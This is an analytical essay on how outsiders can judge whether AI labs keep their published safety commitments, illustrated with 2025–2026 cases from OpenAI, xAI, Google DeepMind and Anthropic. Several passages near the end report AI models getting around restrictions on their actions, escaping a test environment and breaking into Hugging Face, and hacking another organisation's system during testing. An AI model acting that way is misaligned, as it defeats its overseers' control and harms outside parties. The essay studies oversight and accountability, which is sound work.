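# Judging how reliable an AI lab's safety commitment is from a few public invocations

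## What outsiders are trying to estimate

A safety commitment is an AI company's public promise to take a stated protective action if a stated condition is met. The company, or lab, may promise to add safeguards, delay a release or stop training a model. The condition is usually a sign that a model has become dangerous in a particular way, such as being able to talk an untrained person through making a biological weapon. Since 2023, a dozen labs have published such promises in documents called frontier safety frameworks, "frontier" meaning the most capable current models. Regulators and auditors now consult these documents to find out what a lab has promised. Labs have so far had few occasions to keep or break their promises, so outsiders who want to know how far to trust a lab's promise have to work from a handful of cases, most of them described by the lab itself.

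### A promise with a condition

Calder, an invented lab, sells access to a chatbot. Before each release, its staff ask volunteers with no training in biology to plan the production of a dangerous pathogen. Half of them use the new model and half have only a search engine. The model fails the test if the volunteers who use it do much better. Calder promises that when a model fails, it will delay the release until it has built filters that block this kind of help. The trigger for this promise is a model that would fail the test if Calder ran it properly, so a trigger can occur without Calder noticing or admitting it.

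Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments in 2023, gives their general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, the lab must have mitigations Y in place, and it will delay deployment or development if it needs the time. He calls X a tripwire. Nobody can test for the capability directly, since that would mean letting people build weapons, so labs use easier tasks as stand-ins. They can also leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest that the tripwire is near, before a model has plainly crossed it.

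Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks along these lines, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the research group METR, lists twelve that had done so by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Naver, G42 and Magic. Nine of the twelve frameworks gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave them for halting development. The promised actions differ a good deal. In the versions that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) tabulates, OpenAI would add safeguards at its "High" level of danger and halt development at "Critical" until those safeguards met a stricter standard, while Meta would not release a model at "High".

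Labs wrote the early frameworks voluntarily, and Anthropic (2026) still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Two jurisdictions have since given such documents some legal weight, though labs in both still write their own commitments. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, put the fine at up to $1 million per violation but say it is legally unclear what counts as one. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must also keep a framework.

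Triggers are rare partly by design. A threshold is only useful as a warning if it lies above what existing models can do, and the EU code requires at least one risk tier that the model has not yet reached. Each framework covers a few kinds of danger with a few levels for each, so a lab can cross a level for the first time only a few times. If it then keeps the safeguards running, later models that cross the same level test the promise little further. In 2025 several labs applied stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, but there are still very few cases for any one lab and any one kind of promise.

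A promise is easier to check when it applies all the time. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examines eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from fifteen AI companies in 2023. They included making products safe before release and following security practices. Because these duties always apply, an outsider can ask on any date whether a company is meeting them. Outsiders can't check Calder's promise this way until a model fails the test.

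### Reliability depends on the price

Reliability is the probability that the lab takes the promised action when the trigger occurs, at a given cost to the lab:

R(c) = P(promised action taken | trigger occurs, cost = c)

The vertical bar means "given that". The cost can be lost revenue, a lost lead over rivals, or the work of building the safeguard. If Calder has to delay a minor update by two weeks while no rival has anything to launch, R might be 0.95. If the delay would last six months and a competitor will release a similar model next week, R might be 0.3. Calder's reliability depends on the circumstances, so someone who has only seen it handle two-week delays knows rather little about how it would handle a six-month one.

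A well-meaning lab can have low reliability. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic and led the rewriting of its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), his essay defending the new version, he writes that many people at Anthropic sincerely want to reduce risk. He also argues that Anthropic should not bind itself to pause alone, because some rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity, and predicts that no frontier lab will slow down significantly and unilaterally because of such a policy. In the notation above, he expects R to be close to zero when keeping the commitment demands the most of a lab. He helped invent these commitments, and he thinks abandoning one can be the right thing to do. Conversely, a lab that cares little about biological weapons may keep its promise about them because it fears embarrassment or a fine.

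Reliability is also separate from how good the promised safeguard is. Calder could delay its release exactly as promised, then install a filter that a persistent amateur can get around, which would protect hardly anyone. The quality of the document is a separate matter too. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. These scores measure what labs have written down, and Stelling and colleagues warn that practice may differ. The low scores still matter for estimating reliability, because vague wording makes it hard to tell afterwards whether a lab kept its promise.

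### Where a promise can fail

Calder's promise protects people only if it survives until a dangerous model arrives, Calder then declares that the model has failed, and Calder, having declared it, holds back the release. The overall chance is a product:

P(protection when needed) = P(commitment still in force) × P(trigger declared, given that it occurred) × P(promised action taken, given declaration)

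Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having gone well, so multiplying them does not require the steps to be independent. "Protection" means only that the lab takes the promised action. If that action is to use a filter and the filter is weak, the estimate would need to be lowered further.

With invented values, the calculation is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.38. In a hypothetical group of a hundred labs like Calder, each has made the promise and has now trained a model that fails the test. Forty have already dropped or weakened the promise. Of the sixty that still have it, 42 declare the failure and 18 do not. Of those 42, about 38 delay the release and four go ahead anyway. An outsider who can see only the declared cases counts 38 promises kept out of 42, or 90%. The public gets the promised protection in 38 cases out of a hundred. Reliability, which concerns promises still in force,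 is 38 out of 60, or 0.63.

In this example, having more promises survive could raise the total more than having more labs act on the failures they declare. If every lab that declared a failure then acted on it, the total would rise from 38 to 42. If 90 of the hundred promises survived instead of 60, and nothing else changed, it would rise to 57.

Outsiders have to estimate a commitment's chance of survival at the moment it is triggered. That chance may be lower than in a quiet year, because a lab has most reason to reconsider its rules when they are about to put it at a disadvantage. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026 after a model called Astra came near a critical threshold for cyberattacks. A rewrite can tighten a rule as well as loosen it, but Zhu (2026),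 in *Silent Revision*, traced individual commitments through successive versions of the frameworks and found that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Anthropic alone has put nine versions of its policy into effect since September 2023, so an outsider also has to know which version was in force when the commitment was triggered.

The lab largely decides whether to declare that a commitment's trigger has been met. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Californian and European rules, makes this a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence. A lab can use that discretion cautiously, and OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. A lab can also use it to avoid declaring a threshold crossed. Karnofsky writes that under Anthropic's old policy, declaring certain thresholds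 crossed would have obliged the company to pause or slow down alone, and that he felt enormous pressure to find that its models fell short of them, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. But the evidence can be thin enough for reasonable people to decide either way. In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

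Outsiders often cannot confirm even the last step, though it looks the easiest to observe. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) starts from the premise that it is often unclear whether labs adhere to their own frameworks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that no standardised external audits exist. Some small lapses are public only because the lab published them. In a review of its first year under its policy, Anthropic reported, among other things, that it had finished one round of tests three days late.

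A lab can also do better at one step by doing worse at another. Suppose Calder's managers put off declaring any failure until the filters are ready. Calder will then act on every failure it declares, and its visible record will be perfect, but that record will leave out the weeks in which it had a failing model and declared nothing.

The product leaves out voluntary restraint. Anthropic amended its policy in April 2026 to make clear that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, even if the policy does not require it. So 0.38 would be the chance that the promise itself restrains the lab. The chance that a dangerous model is released without safeguards could be lower than the remaining 0.62, depending on how often labs hold back when no rule requires it.

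### How far one case should move an estimate

Suppose Calder announces that a model has failed and delays its release. To judge how much this should change their opinion of Calder's safety commitment, an outsider can compare two hypotheses. One is that the commitment is robust, meaning Calder would keep it even against its other interests. The other is that it is opportunistic, meaning Calder keeps it only when doing so requires little sacrifice or happens to suit it.

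The probability that an outsider gives to "robust" before the delay is the prior, and the probability after taking the delay into account is the posterior. What connects them is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the delay is if the commitment is robust than if it is opportunistic. Bayes' rule is simplest in odds, where a probability of 25% becomes 1 to 3:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

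Suppose the prior probability that the commitment is robust is 25%. A robust commitment would have produced the delay with probability 0.9. An opportunistic one would have produced it with probability 0.6, because the delay was short and Calder had bugs to fix anyway. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, which raises the odds from 1:3 to 1:2 and gives a posterior of 33%. The outsider should still think the commitment is more likely opportunistic than robust, even though Calder did what it had promised.

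One pause does not prove that a lab is reliable. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that at the end of November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. In the essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes more broadly that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that its track record validates its strategy. Choices that require a real sacrifice are better evidence than those that don't, since an opportunistic lab would seldom make them. But this is the company's own account of its choices in general, and it doesn't show whether Anthropic would keep a particular written promise when the trigger occurs and keeping it means giving up a lot.

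A single reversal is evidence against a lab's commitment, but it doesn't prove that the lab's promises are worthless. Labs with robust commitments also revise their rules, because tests become outdated and thresholds turn out to measure the wrong thing. If a robust lab would drop a given promise with probability 0.2 and an opportunistic one with probability 0.5, the likelihood ratio is 0.4. A prior probability of 25% that the lab is robust then falls by about half, to 12%.

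A promise can also do some good before the lab abandons it. Karnofsky argues that Anthropic's models would not resist requests for help with chemical and biological weapons as well as they do without something very like the old policy, which got many separate teams to work on the problem together. He led the rewrite of that policy, so he has a stake in this account, but Anthropic did build its filters for such requests while the old promise was in force.

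## Deciding what would count as keeping the commitment

An outsider who wants to score a lab's promises should write the scoring rules before looking at what the lab did. That means turning the policy into a short sheet of facts that would settle the matter. For Calder's promise to hold back a model that fails its pathogen test, the sheet might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version in force | Version 2, in effect since 1 March |
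| Trigger | Volunteers with the model complete at least twice as many steps as volunteers with a search engine |
| Who declares it | Calder's head of safety, though an outside test with the same result also counts |
| Required action | No release to customers, paid previews included |
| Deadline | From the day the results come in |
| Exceptions | Up to fifty named outside testers |
| Conditions for resuming | Filters block 95% of a fixed set of dangerous requests |

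Most of these entries go beyond Calder's words. For example, Calder promised to act if the volunteers with the model did "much better", and the scorer had to turn that into a number. This is fine as long as the sheet shows which entries come from Calder and which the scorer supplied.

The version needs care because labs replace their policies. METR based *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* on the texts current in December 2025. xAI replaced its text at the end of that month, Anthropic in February 2026 and Google in April. A lab may also have two documents in force at once. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary from the research institute GovAI, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI now keep separate frameworks to satisfy regulators. A lab could comply with one document and break the other, so the sheet has to name which one it means.

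For the required action, the verb matters most. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) states that if a running system would unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe, the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" until it has a more targeted response. That sentence has a trigger, an action and a condition for resuming, but "may" makes the shutdown optional, so xAI can't break it and it doesn't belong on the sheet.

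Conditions for resuming often depend on the lab's judgement. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. An outsider can check that this review took place, but has no independent way to measure whether the risks were sufficiently minimized. Deadlines are much easier to check. In an early draft of its framework, xAI planned to publish an update within three months, and it took six.

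### Why the rules come first

Most policy texts allow several readings, and a scorer who already knows what the lab did will be tempted to pick the one that gives the verdict they expect. Suppose a clause has three defensible readings, and a lab with a robust commitment would satisfy each with probability 0.6, while a lab with an opportunistic one would satisfy each with probability 0.4. If the scorer picks one reading in advance, finding that the lab kept its commitment favors the robust lab by a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

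A sympathetic scorer who waits and then accepts any of the three readings that the lab happened to satisfy will find the promise kept 94% of the time for the robust lab (1 − 0.4³) and 78% for the opportunistic one (1 − 0.6³). The ratio falls to 1.2, so a finding of "kept" does less to distinguish the labs. A hostile scorer who waits and then insists on all three readings will find a breach 78% of the time for the robust lab and 94% for the opportunistic one, so a finding of "broken" also does little to distinguish them. These figures assume that the readings are independent, but real readings overlap, which would make the effect smaller.

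A lab can publish its preferred interpretation of a commitment alongside the release that interpretation excuses. The scorer should use the text as it stood the day before the release and apply any clarification only to later cases. It also helps to find out how people read the clause before anyone had a stake in its meaning.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and a clause that OpenAI called ambiguous

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity. According to the accompanying safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all of OpenAI's three hacking tests.

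OpenAI's safeguards against customer misuse included training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations and restricting suspicious accounts. These safeguards had significant gaps. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute needed about ten hours to find a single message that got around the monitor on many kinds of request. OpenAI still judged the risk sufficiently minimized, which is the standard it had set itself.

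The dispute was about a different danger, that a misaligned model might sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere while OpenAI's own staff were using it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that a High rating in cybersecurity also required safeguards against this, and that OpenAI had gone ahead without them. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed this model lacked. The company said it was confident it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified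 them before the release.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the blog AI Lab Watch, read the framework carefully when it came out in April 2025, ten months before the dispute. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he listed what a High rating in cybersecurity would trigger, including safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use, which he marked "probably". He had no release to attack or defend at the time, and he reached the same reading as the critics, though with some doubt. Their reading is the more natural one, but the framework's wording really is ambiguous.

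Even on OpenAI's reading, it kept the commitment only if the model lacked long-range autonomy, and its evidence for that is weak. OpenAI concedes in the system card that it has no robust tests for autonomy and relied on proxies. In the same card, it describes the model's hacking runs as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy" and reports that US government testers saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours of work. OpenAI applied the stricter rule to hacking skill because it could not rule the danger out, but didn't apply it to autonomy because it had no evidence of danger.

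The card also shows that the disputed safeguards were not in place. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it wrote that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal use. If the critics are right about what the framework required, OpenAI did not meet the requirement.

### Grok Code Fast 1 and a numerical limit

xAI's promise was much more precise. In the framework it published on 20 August 2025, the company made it a criterion for deploying a system that the model's dishonesty rate be "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a public test that puts the same question to a model neutrally and under pressure to lie, then checks whether it contradicts itself. One item asks whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. The model answers once as a plain assistant and once as a marketing assistant whose job is to attract tourists.

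Six days later, xAI reported a rate of 71.9% for a new coding model in its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), but released the model anyway. xAI saw no serious concern in the result because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. It also said the model knew less about weapons and hacking than its predecessor, Grok 4, and judged the overall risk low. But xAI says in the same card that it ran the test because customers can use the model for general chat.

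*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on AI Lab Watch, objects that the limit applied "full stop", whatever the model was for. One passage near the end of the framework might help xAI. In it, the company allows that for some "type of release" the expected benefits may outweigh the risks a benchmark identifies, and gives the example of lending a model with strong hacking skills to trusted defenders. xAI did not cite this passage in the model card or make any argument about benefits. Four months later, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) restated the limit in the same words.

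Even a numerical limit leaves a scorer with choices. Microsoft's catalogue page for a later xAI model, *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, gives a dishonesty rate of 47% when the model reasons before answering and 63% when it doesn't. xAI had not specified which setting counts. A scorer drawing up the sheet in August 2025 could have decided that every setting open to customers must pass. xAI published a single figure for Grok Code Fast 1, far over the limit, so that model doesn't raise this problem.

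The AI Lab Watch post also argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of losing control of an AI system. If that is right, the release did little harm. The release is still evidence about how reliable xAI's commitment is, since xAI chose the limit itself and exceeded it within a week.

### Deep Think and the need for a new evaluation

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) commits the company to a risk assessment when it first releases a new frontier model, and to another for any later version that has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Whether Google has kept this commitment depends on what counts as "material", which Google decides, partly from its own benchmark tests.

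On 12 February 2026 Google upgraded Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems in science and engineering. Its announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, called this a "major upgrade" and reported a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The earlier Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the Midas Project's investigations. The group complained that Google had not published a new risk evaluation.

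Google first told the Midas Project that Deep Think was running on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluation therefore applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these had confirmed the model was safe to launch. If the existing evaluation still applied, the commitment required nothing more. Otherwise, whether Google kept it depends on what the additional evaluations were, and Google did not describe them in that reply.

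Google's later statements count against its first answer. A week after the upgrade, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro and said the model's improved "core intelligence" had first appeared in Deep Think the week before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google introduces Gemini 3.1 Pro model* (2026). Google's *Gemini Drop February 2026* (2026) lists Deep Think as part of the Gemini 3.1 release. Google had also set a precedent in August 2025, when it released an earlier Deep Think and published a full safety review under its framework because of what it called "exceptional differences" from previous models, according to The Decoder.

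But Google may have done the assessment on time. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes a full evaluation under the company's framework, "focusing on Deep Think mode", and reports that the model reached none of the framework's critical levels. It dates the results only to February 2026, so the tests could have come before or after the upgrade. The framework in force at the time did not require Google to publish such assessments. In its disclosure section, Google said that it aimed to share information with governments if a model reached a critical level and posed an unmitigated risk to the public, and that it might consider informing other organisations. Google would therefore have breached the framework by skipping the assessment, but not by leaving it unpublished.

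A scorer who used the current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) would judge this case by the wrong rule. Under the version in force in February, a material increase in performance was enough to require a new assessment. Google's stated reason was that such an increase could undermine its justification for accepting the model's risks. Since April 2026, a material increase requires a new assessment only if Google believes it could undermine that justification.

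### Escape clauses

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, records that Anthropic's commitment included an exception from the start. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version made the exception much easier to invoke. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of its danger thresholds without "equivalent" protections. Anthropic said it would then also invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

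The first version would have applied only in a crisis, while ordinary competition could satisfy the second. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle, even before it dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. Many people had taken that commitment to be binding, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct the impression.

A lab that lowers its safeguards under such a clause hasn't broken its word, because it announced the exception in advance. But it hasn't kept a promise in the ordinary sense either, because the public doesn't get the protection. Suppose a lab faces ten triggers, acts on five, breaks its promise once and uses its escape clause four times. It kept its promise in five of the six cases where the promise still applied, or 83%, but the public got the protection in only half of all ten cases. Both figures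 are worth reporting. The scorer should also check that the clause's conditions were met, because lowering the safeguards when no rival had come near the threshold would be a breach.

Google gets a similar effect without a separate exception. When it judges whether its safeguards are good enough for a release, it may consider what rival models can do and how well their makers protect them. Google DeepMind reasons that if similar models are already available with few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. The scorer would record a weaker safeguard justified this way as a kept promise, so they should note when a lab has relied on the comparison.

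### Restraint, will and ability

A lab sometimes holds a model back when none of its rules require it to. This is some evidence of how cautious the lab is, but it doesn't show what the lab does when a commitment requires it to act. OpenAI's pauses in 2026, for instance, count as keeping a commitment only to the extent that its framework required them.

A lab that breaks a promise may have been unwilling or unable to keep it. Williams and Freund relay Karnofsky's claim that some of the highest levels of security against theft are not currently possible. A lab that promised only such security would fail even if it wanted to succeed. But Anthropic's old policy also required a pause if the safeguards were not in place. A lab can always stop training a model or decline to release it, so being unable to build the safeguards would not excuse it from pausing.

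The scorer can ask whether the lab could have done anything to keep the promise. xAI could have withheld Grok Code Fast 1 until it scored below 50%. OpenAI had neither good tests for autonomy nor adequate monitoring, and probably couldn't have produced them in a week, but it could have postponed the release or changed the wording of its framework before releasing.

Why a lab failed to keep its promise helps predict whether it will fail again. A lab that was unable to keep it may become able with more engineering, whereas one that was unwilling will probably become less willing as keeping it requires giving up more. Both count as failures because people relying on the promise go unprotected either way. The scorer should record the cause next to the score but not score the failure more leniently because of it.

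### Five codes and two readings

With the sheet filled in, each duty gets one of five codes:

- Kept: the trigger occurred and the lab took the whole action by the deadline.
- Partly kept: the lab took some of the action, or took it late.
- Broken: the trigger occurred, no exception applied, and the lab did not take the action.
- Excepted: the lab did not take the action, but an exception in the text covered the case.
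- Not required: the trigger did not occur, or the text demanded nothing. Discretionary restraint belongs here.

The scorer should code each duty separately. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's safeguards against misuse and its safeguards against misalignment are separate items, and a single code for the whole release would not distinguish them.

When the wording or the facts are disputed, the scorer can code the case twice, once strictly and once leniently. In the strict coding, the scorer takes words in their ordinary sense, accepts an exception only if the lab invoked it at the time, and credits an action only if public evidence shows that it happened in time. In the lenient coding, the scorer accepts the lab's interpretation wherever the wording can support it, accepts the lab's account of what it did, and allows any exception in the text.

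| Disputed duty | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: safeguards against misalignment for GPT-5.3-Codex | Broken | Not required |
| xAI: dishonesty rate below 50% for Grok Code Fast 1 | Broken | Excepted |
| Google: new risk assessment for the upgraded Deep Think | Partly kept | Kept |

If a partly kept promise counts as half, the strict score is 0.5 out of 3, or 17%, and the lenient score is 1 out of 1, or 100%. On the lenient reading, Google's case counts as a success and the other two are excluded, so the 100% is based on a single case. These percentages pool three companies and are not an estimate for any of them, but the choice of reading matters for a single lab too. A lab with four clear successes and one case like xAI's would score 80% on the strict reading and 100% on the lenient one.

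For xAI, the lenient reading depends on an exception the company never claimed, so "broken" is the better code. OpenAI's case is closer, but the natural reading of its framework and its thin evidence on autonomy both favour "broken". For Google, the public evidence isn't enough to choose between the two codes, but the company could settle the question by publishing its test dates.

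## The public record of invocations in 2025 and 2026

An invocation occurs when a lab says that a model has met a trigger and acts, or says it is acting, on its commitment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each announced at least one since spring 2025. The table lists these, along with the pauses and restricted releases that are easily mistaken for them. Where the strict and lenient readings give different codes, the strict one comes first.

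| Start | Case | Declared trigger and rule | Action and length | Public since | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring to August 2025 | Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think | Early-warning levels, which call for a response plan | Faster work on safeguards; no end date | Release of each model's safety report | Partly kept / kept |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out help with weapons; policy required ASL-3 safeguards | Filters and tighter security; no end date | Same day | Kept |
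| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI: ChatGPT agent | High in biology; no release without safeguards | Safeguards at release; no end date | Same day | Kept |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity; same rule | Safeguards against misuse, not misalignment | Same day | Misuse: kept. Misalignment: broken / not required |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview | None | Access for selected organisations only; open-ended | Same day | Not required |
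| By June 2026 | OpenAI: long-running model | None | No staff access; length unknown | 20 July | Not required |
| 19 July 2026 | OpenAI: stop after the Hugging Face break-in | None | Halt to hacking tests and much tool use; lifted in stages | 21 July to 18 August | Not required, but disputed |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI: Astra | Critical in cybersecurity; halt development until safeguards are specified | Pause of some Astra work; release on 3 September | Same day | Halt: partly kept / kept. Release: kept |
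| Early August 2026 | OpenAI: some reinforcement learning | None | Two-week pause | 18 August | Not required |
| August 2026 or earlier | OpenAI: largest planned run | None | Still on hold on 18 August | 18 August | Not required |
| 20 September 2026 | OpenAI: most capable models | None | Pause of training and testing until 1 October | 25–26 September | Not required |
| Autumn 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | None named | Later release; length unknown | 18 November | Not required / kept |
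| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra | High in AI self-improvement; tighter security | Security measures; no end date | Same day | Partly kept / kept |
| End of November 2026 | Anthropic: new advanced models | None | No general release; open-ended | Same week | Not required |

### Thresholds that called for safeguards

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for the first time. These combine tighter security against theft of the model with filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out that any earlier model could give an untrained person serious help with such a weapon. It said it could no longer rule this out for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model could give such help.

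Anthropic called the step precautionary, but its policy required it. If the company couldn't show that a model was below the threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. Anthropic therefore clearly kept its commitment, at least under the version of the policy in force that day. It had amended the policy eight days earlier to exclude some attacks by insiders from the security standard.

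OpenAI reasoned in much the same way two months later. On 17 July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that the agent had reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had already outlined in June the safeguards and outside testing it was preparing for models that would soon reach High in biology. The safeguards came with the release, so the code is "kept", though OpenAI itself judged whether they were good enough.

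Cybersecurity came next. *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reported in December that the company was now assuming new models could be High risk, and GPT-5.3-Codex received that rating in February 2026. OpenAI implemented its safeguards against misuse but not the disputed ones against misalignment, so that release has two entries under "code".

In November 2026 OpenAI also placed GPT-6.2 Astra in the High tier for AI self-improvement, according to a headline carried with EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI has therefore declared a model High in each of the three dangers its April 2025 framework tracks. For self-improvement, that framework mainly requires security against theft. OpenAI has publicly described a lot of security work, but outsiders can't inspect it, so a strict scorer would rate the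 commitment no higher than "partly kept".

Google DeepMind sets early-warning levels slightly below its critical levels. In the spring of 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the early-warning level for hacking, and in August that Deep Think had reached the one for weapons of mass destruction. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of the big labs' 2025 policies, quotes the rules for what happens next, which require internal councils to review and approve a response plan. Google said it was speeding up its work on safeguards but did not publish the plan, so the commitment again counts as "partly kept" on the strict reading. The early-warning levels are also the mildest triggers in the table, because a lab can meet their requirements by planning.

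Meta and xAI appear to have declared no threshold crossed. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system during testing (Rep. Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). An incident like this counts as an invocation only if the lab says its framework called for action. By the same test, xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1 is a possible breach rather than an invocation.

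### Which of OpenAI's pauses its framework required

Seven of the nine pauses, delays and restricted releases in the table are OpenAI's. Two rules in its Preparedness Framework could have required them. The first bars OpenAI from releasing a High model without sufficient safeguards. The second is stricter and requires safeguards during development of Critical models, even if OpenAI plans no release. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI also promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards that would be adequate for the Critical level.

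OpenAI suspended its staff's access to an unreleased model, built to work alone for very long periods, after the model repeatedly got around restrictions on its actions. The company described this on 20 July 2026 in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, but gave no dates for the suspension. Staff had regained limited access several weeks earlier, so outsiders learned of the suspension only after it was over.

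OpenAI suspended use at its own discretion, citing no threshold or rule. Use by staff isn't a release, so the rule for High models did not apply. The clause at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute concerns large-scale internal use, and this use was limited. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers some internal uses in which a model might circumvent oversight, which is close to what happened here, but the company didn't invoke it. Instead, it presented the suspension as a lesson in careful deployment.

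On 19 July 2026, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity and halted its hacking tests. The next day it connected the activity to a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had carried out after escaping a test environment. The public heard about it on 21 July. These dates come from *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the company's later report. OpenAI also stopped using its frontier models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then let workloads resume one at a time, as it explained a month later in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

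OpenAI did not declare in July that any threshold had been reached, so by its own account nothing required the stop. Some of the safety experts Fortune consulted that week thought the models involved might already have reached Critical, though the public evidence doesn't settle whether they had. If the experts were right, OpenAI's promise to halt development already applied, and stopping some tests and some tool use would not have fulfilled it.

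**Astra.** OpenAI did declare a trigger for Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. On the night of 6 August, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in the model. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI announced its conclusion the next day and said it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use in which Astra could take actions.

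According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required the slowdown, which Axios said could be the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of its hacking ability. The Astra slowdown is therefore a real invocation. Whether OpenAI did everything it had promised depends on what "halt" means. OpenAI paused the work that did not meet the new requirements, and on 18 August it reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. But some training and testing of Astra met the requirements and continued.

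A lenient scorer can point out that the framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has *specified* adequate safeguards. OpenAI listed stricter controls in the same announcement, so on this reading the halt could end almost as soon as it began. OpenAI also acted on a possibility, while the requirement applies to a model that "reaches" the threshold. A strict scorer would answer that halting development means stopping all of it, and that a list of controls in a blog post is not yet a standard for Critical models. "Partly kept" seems the better code, because OpenAI acted quickly and gave something up, but there is no public sign that it ever stopped developing Astra altogether.

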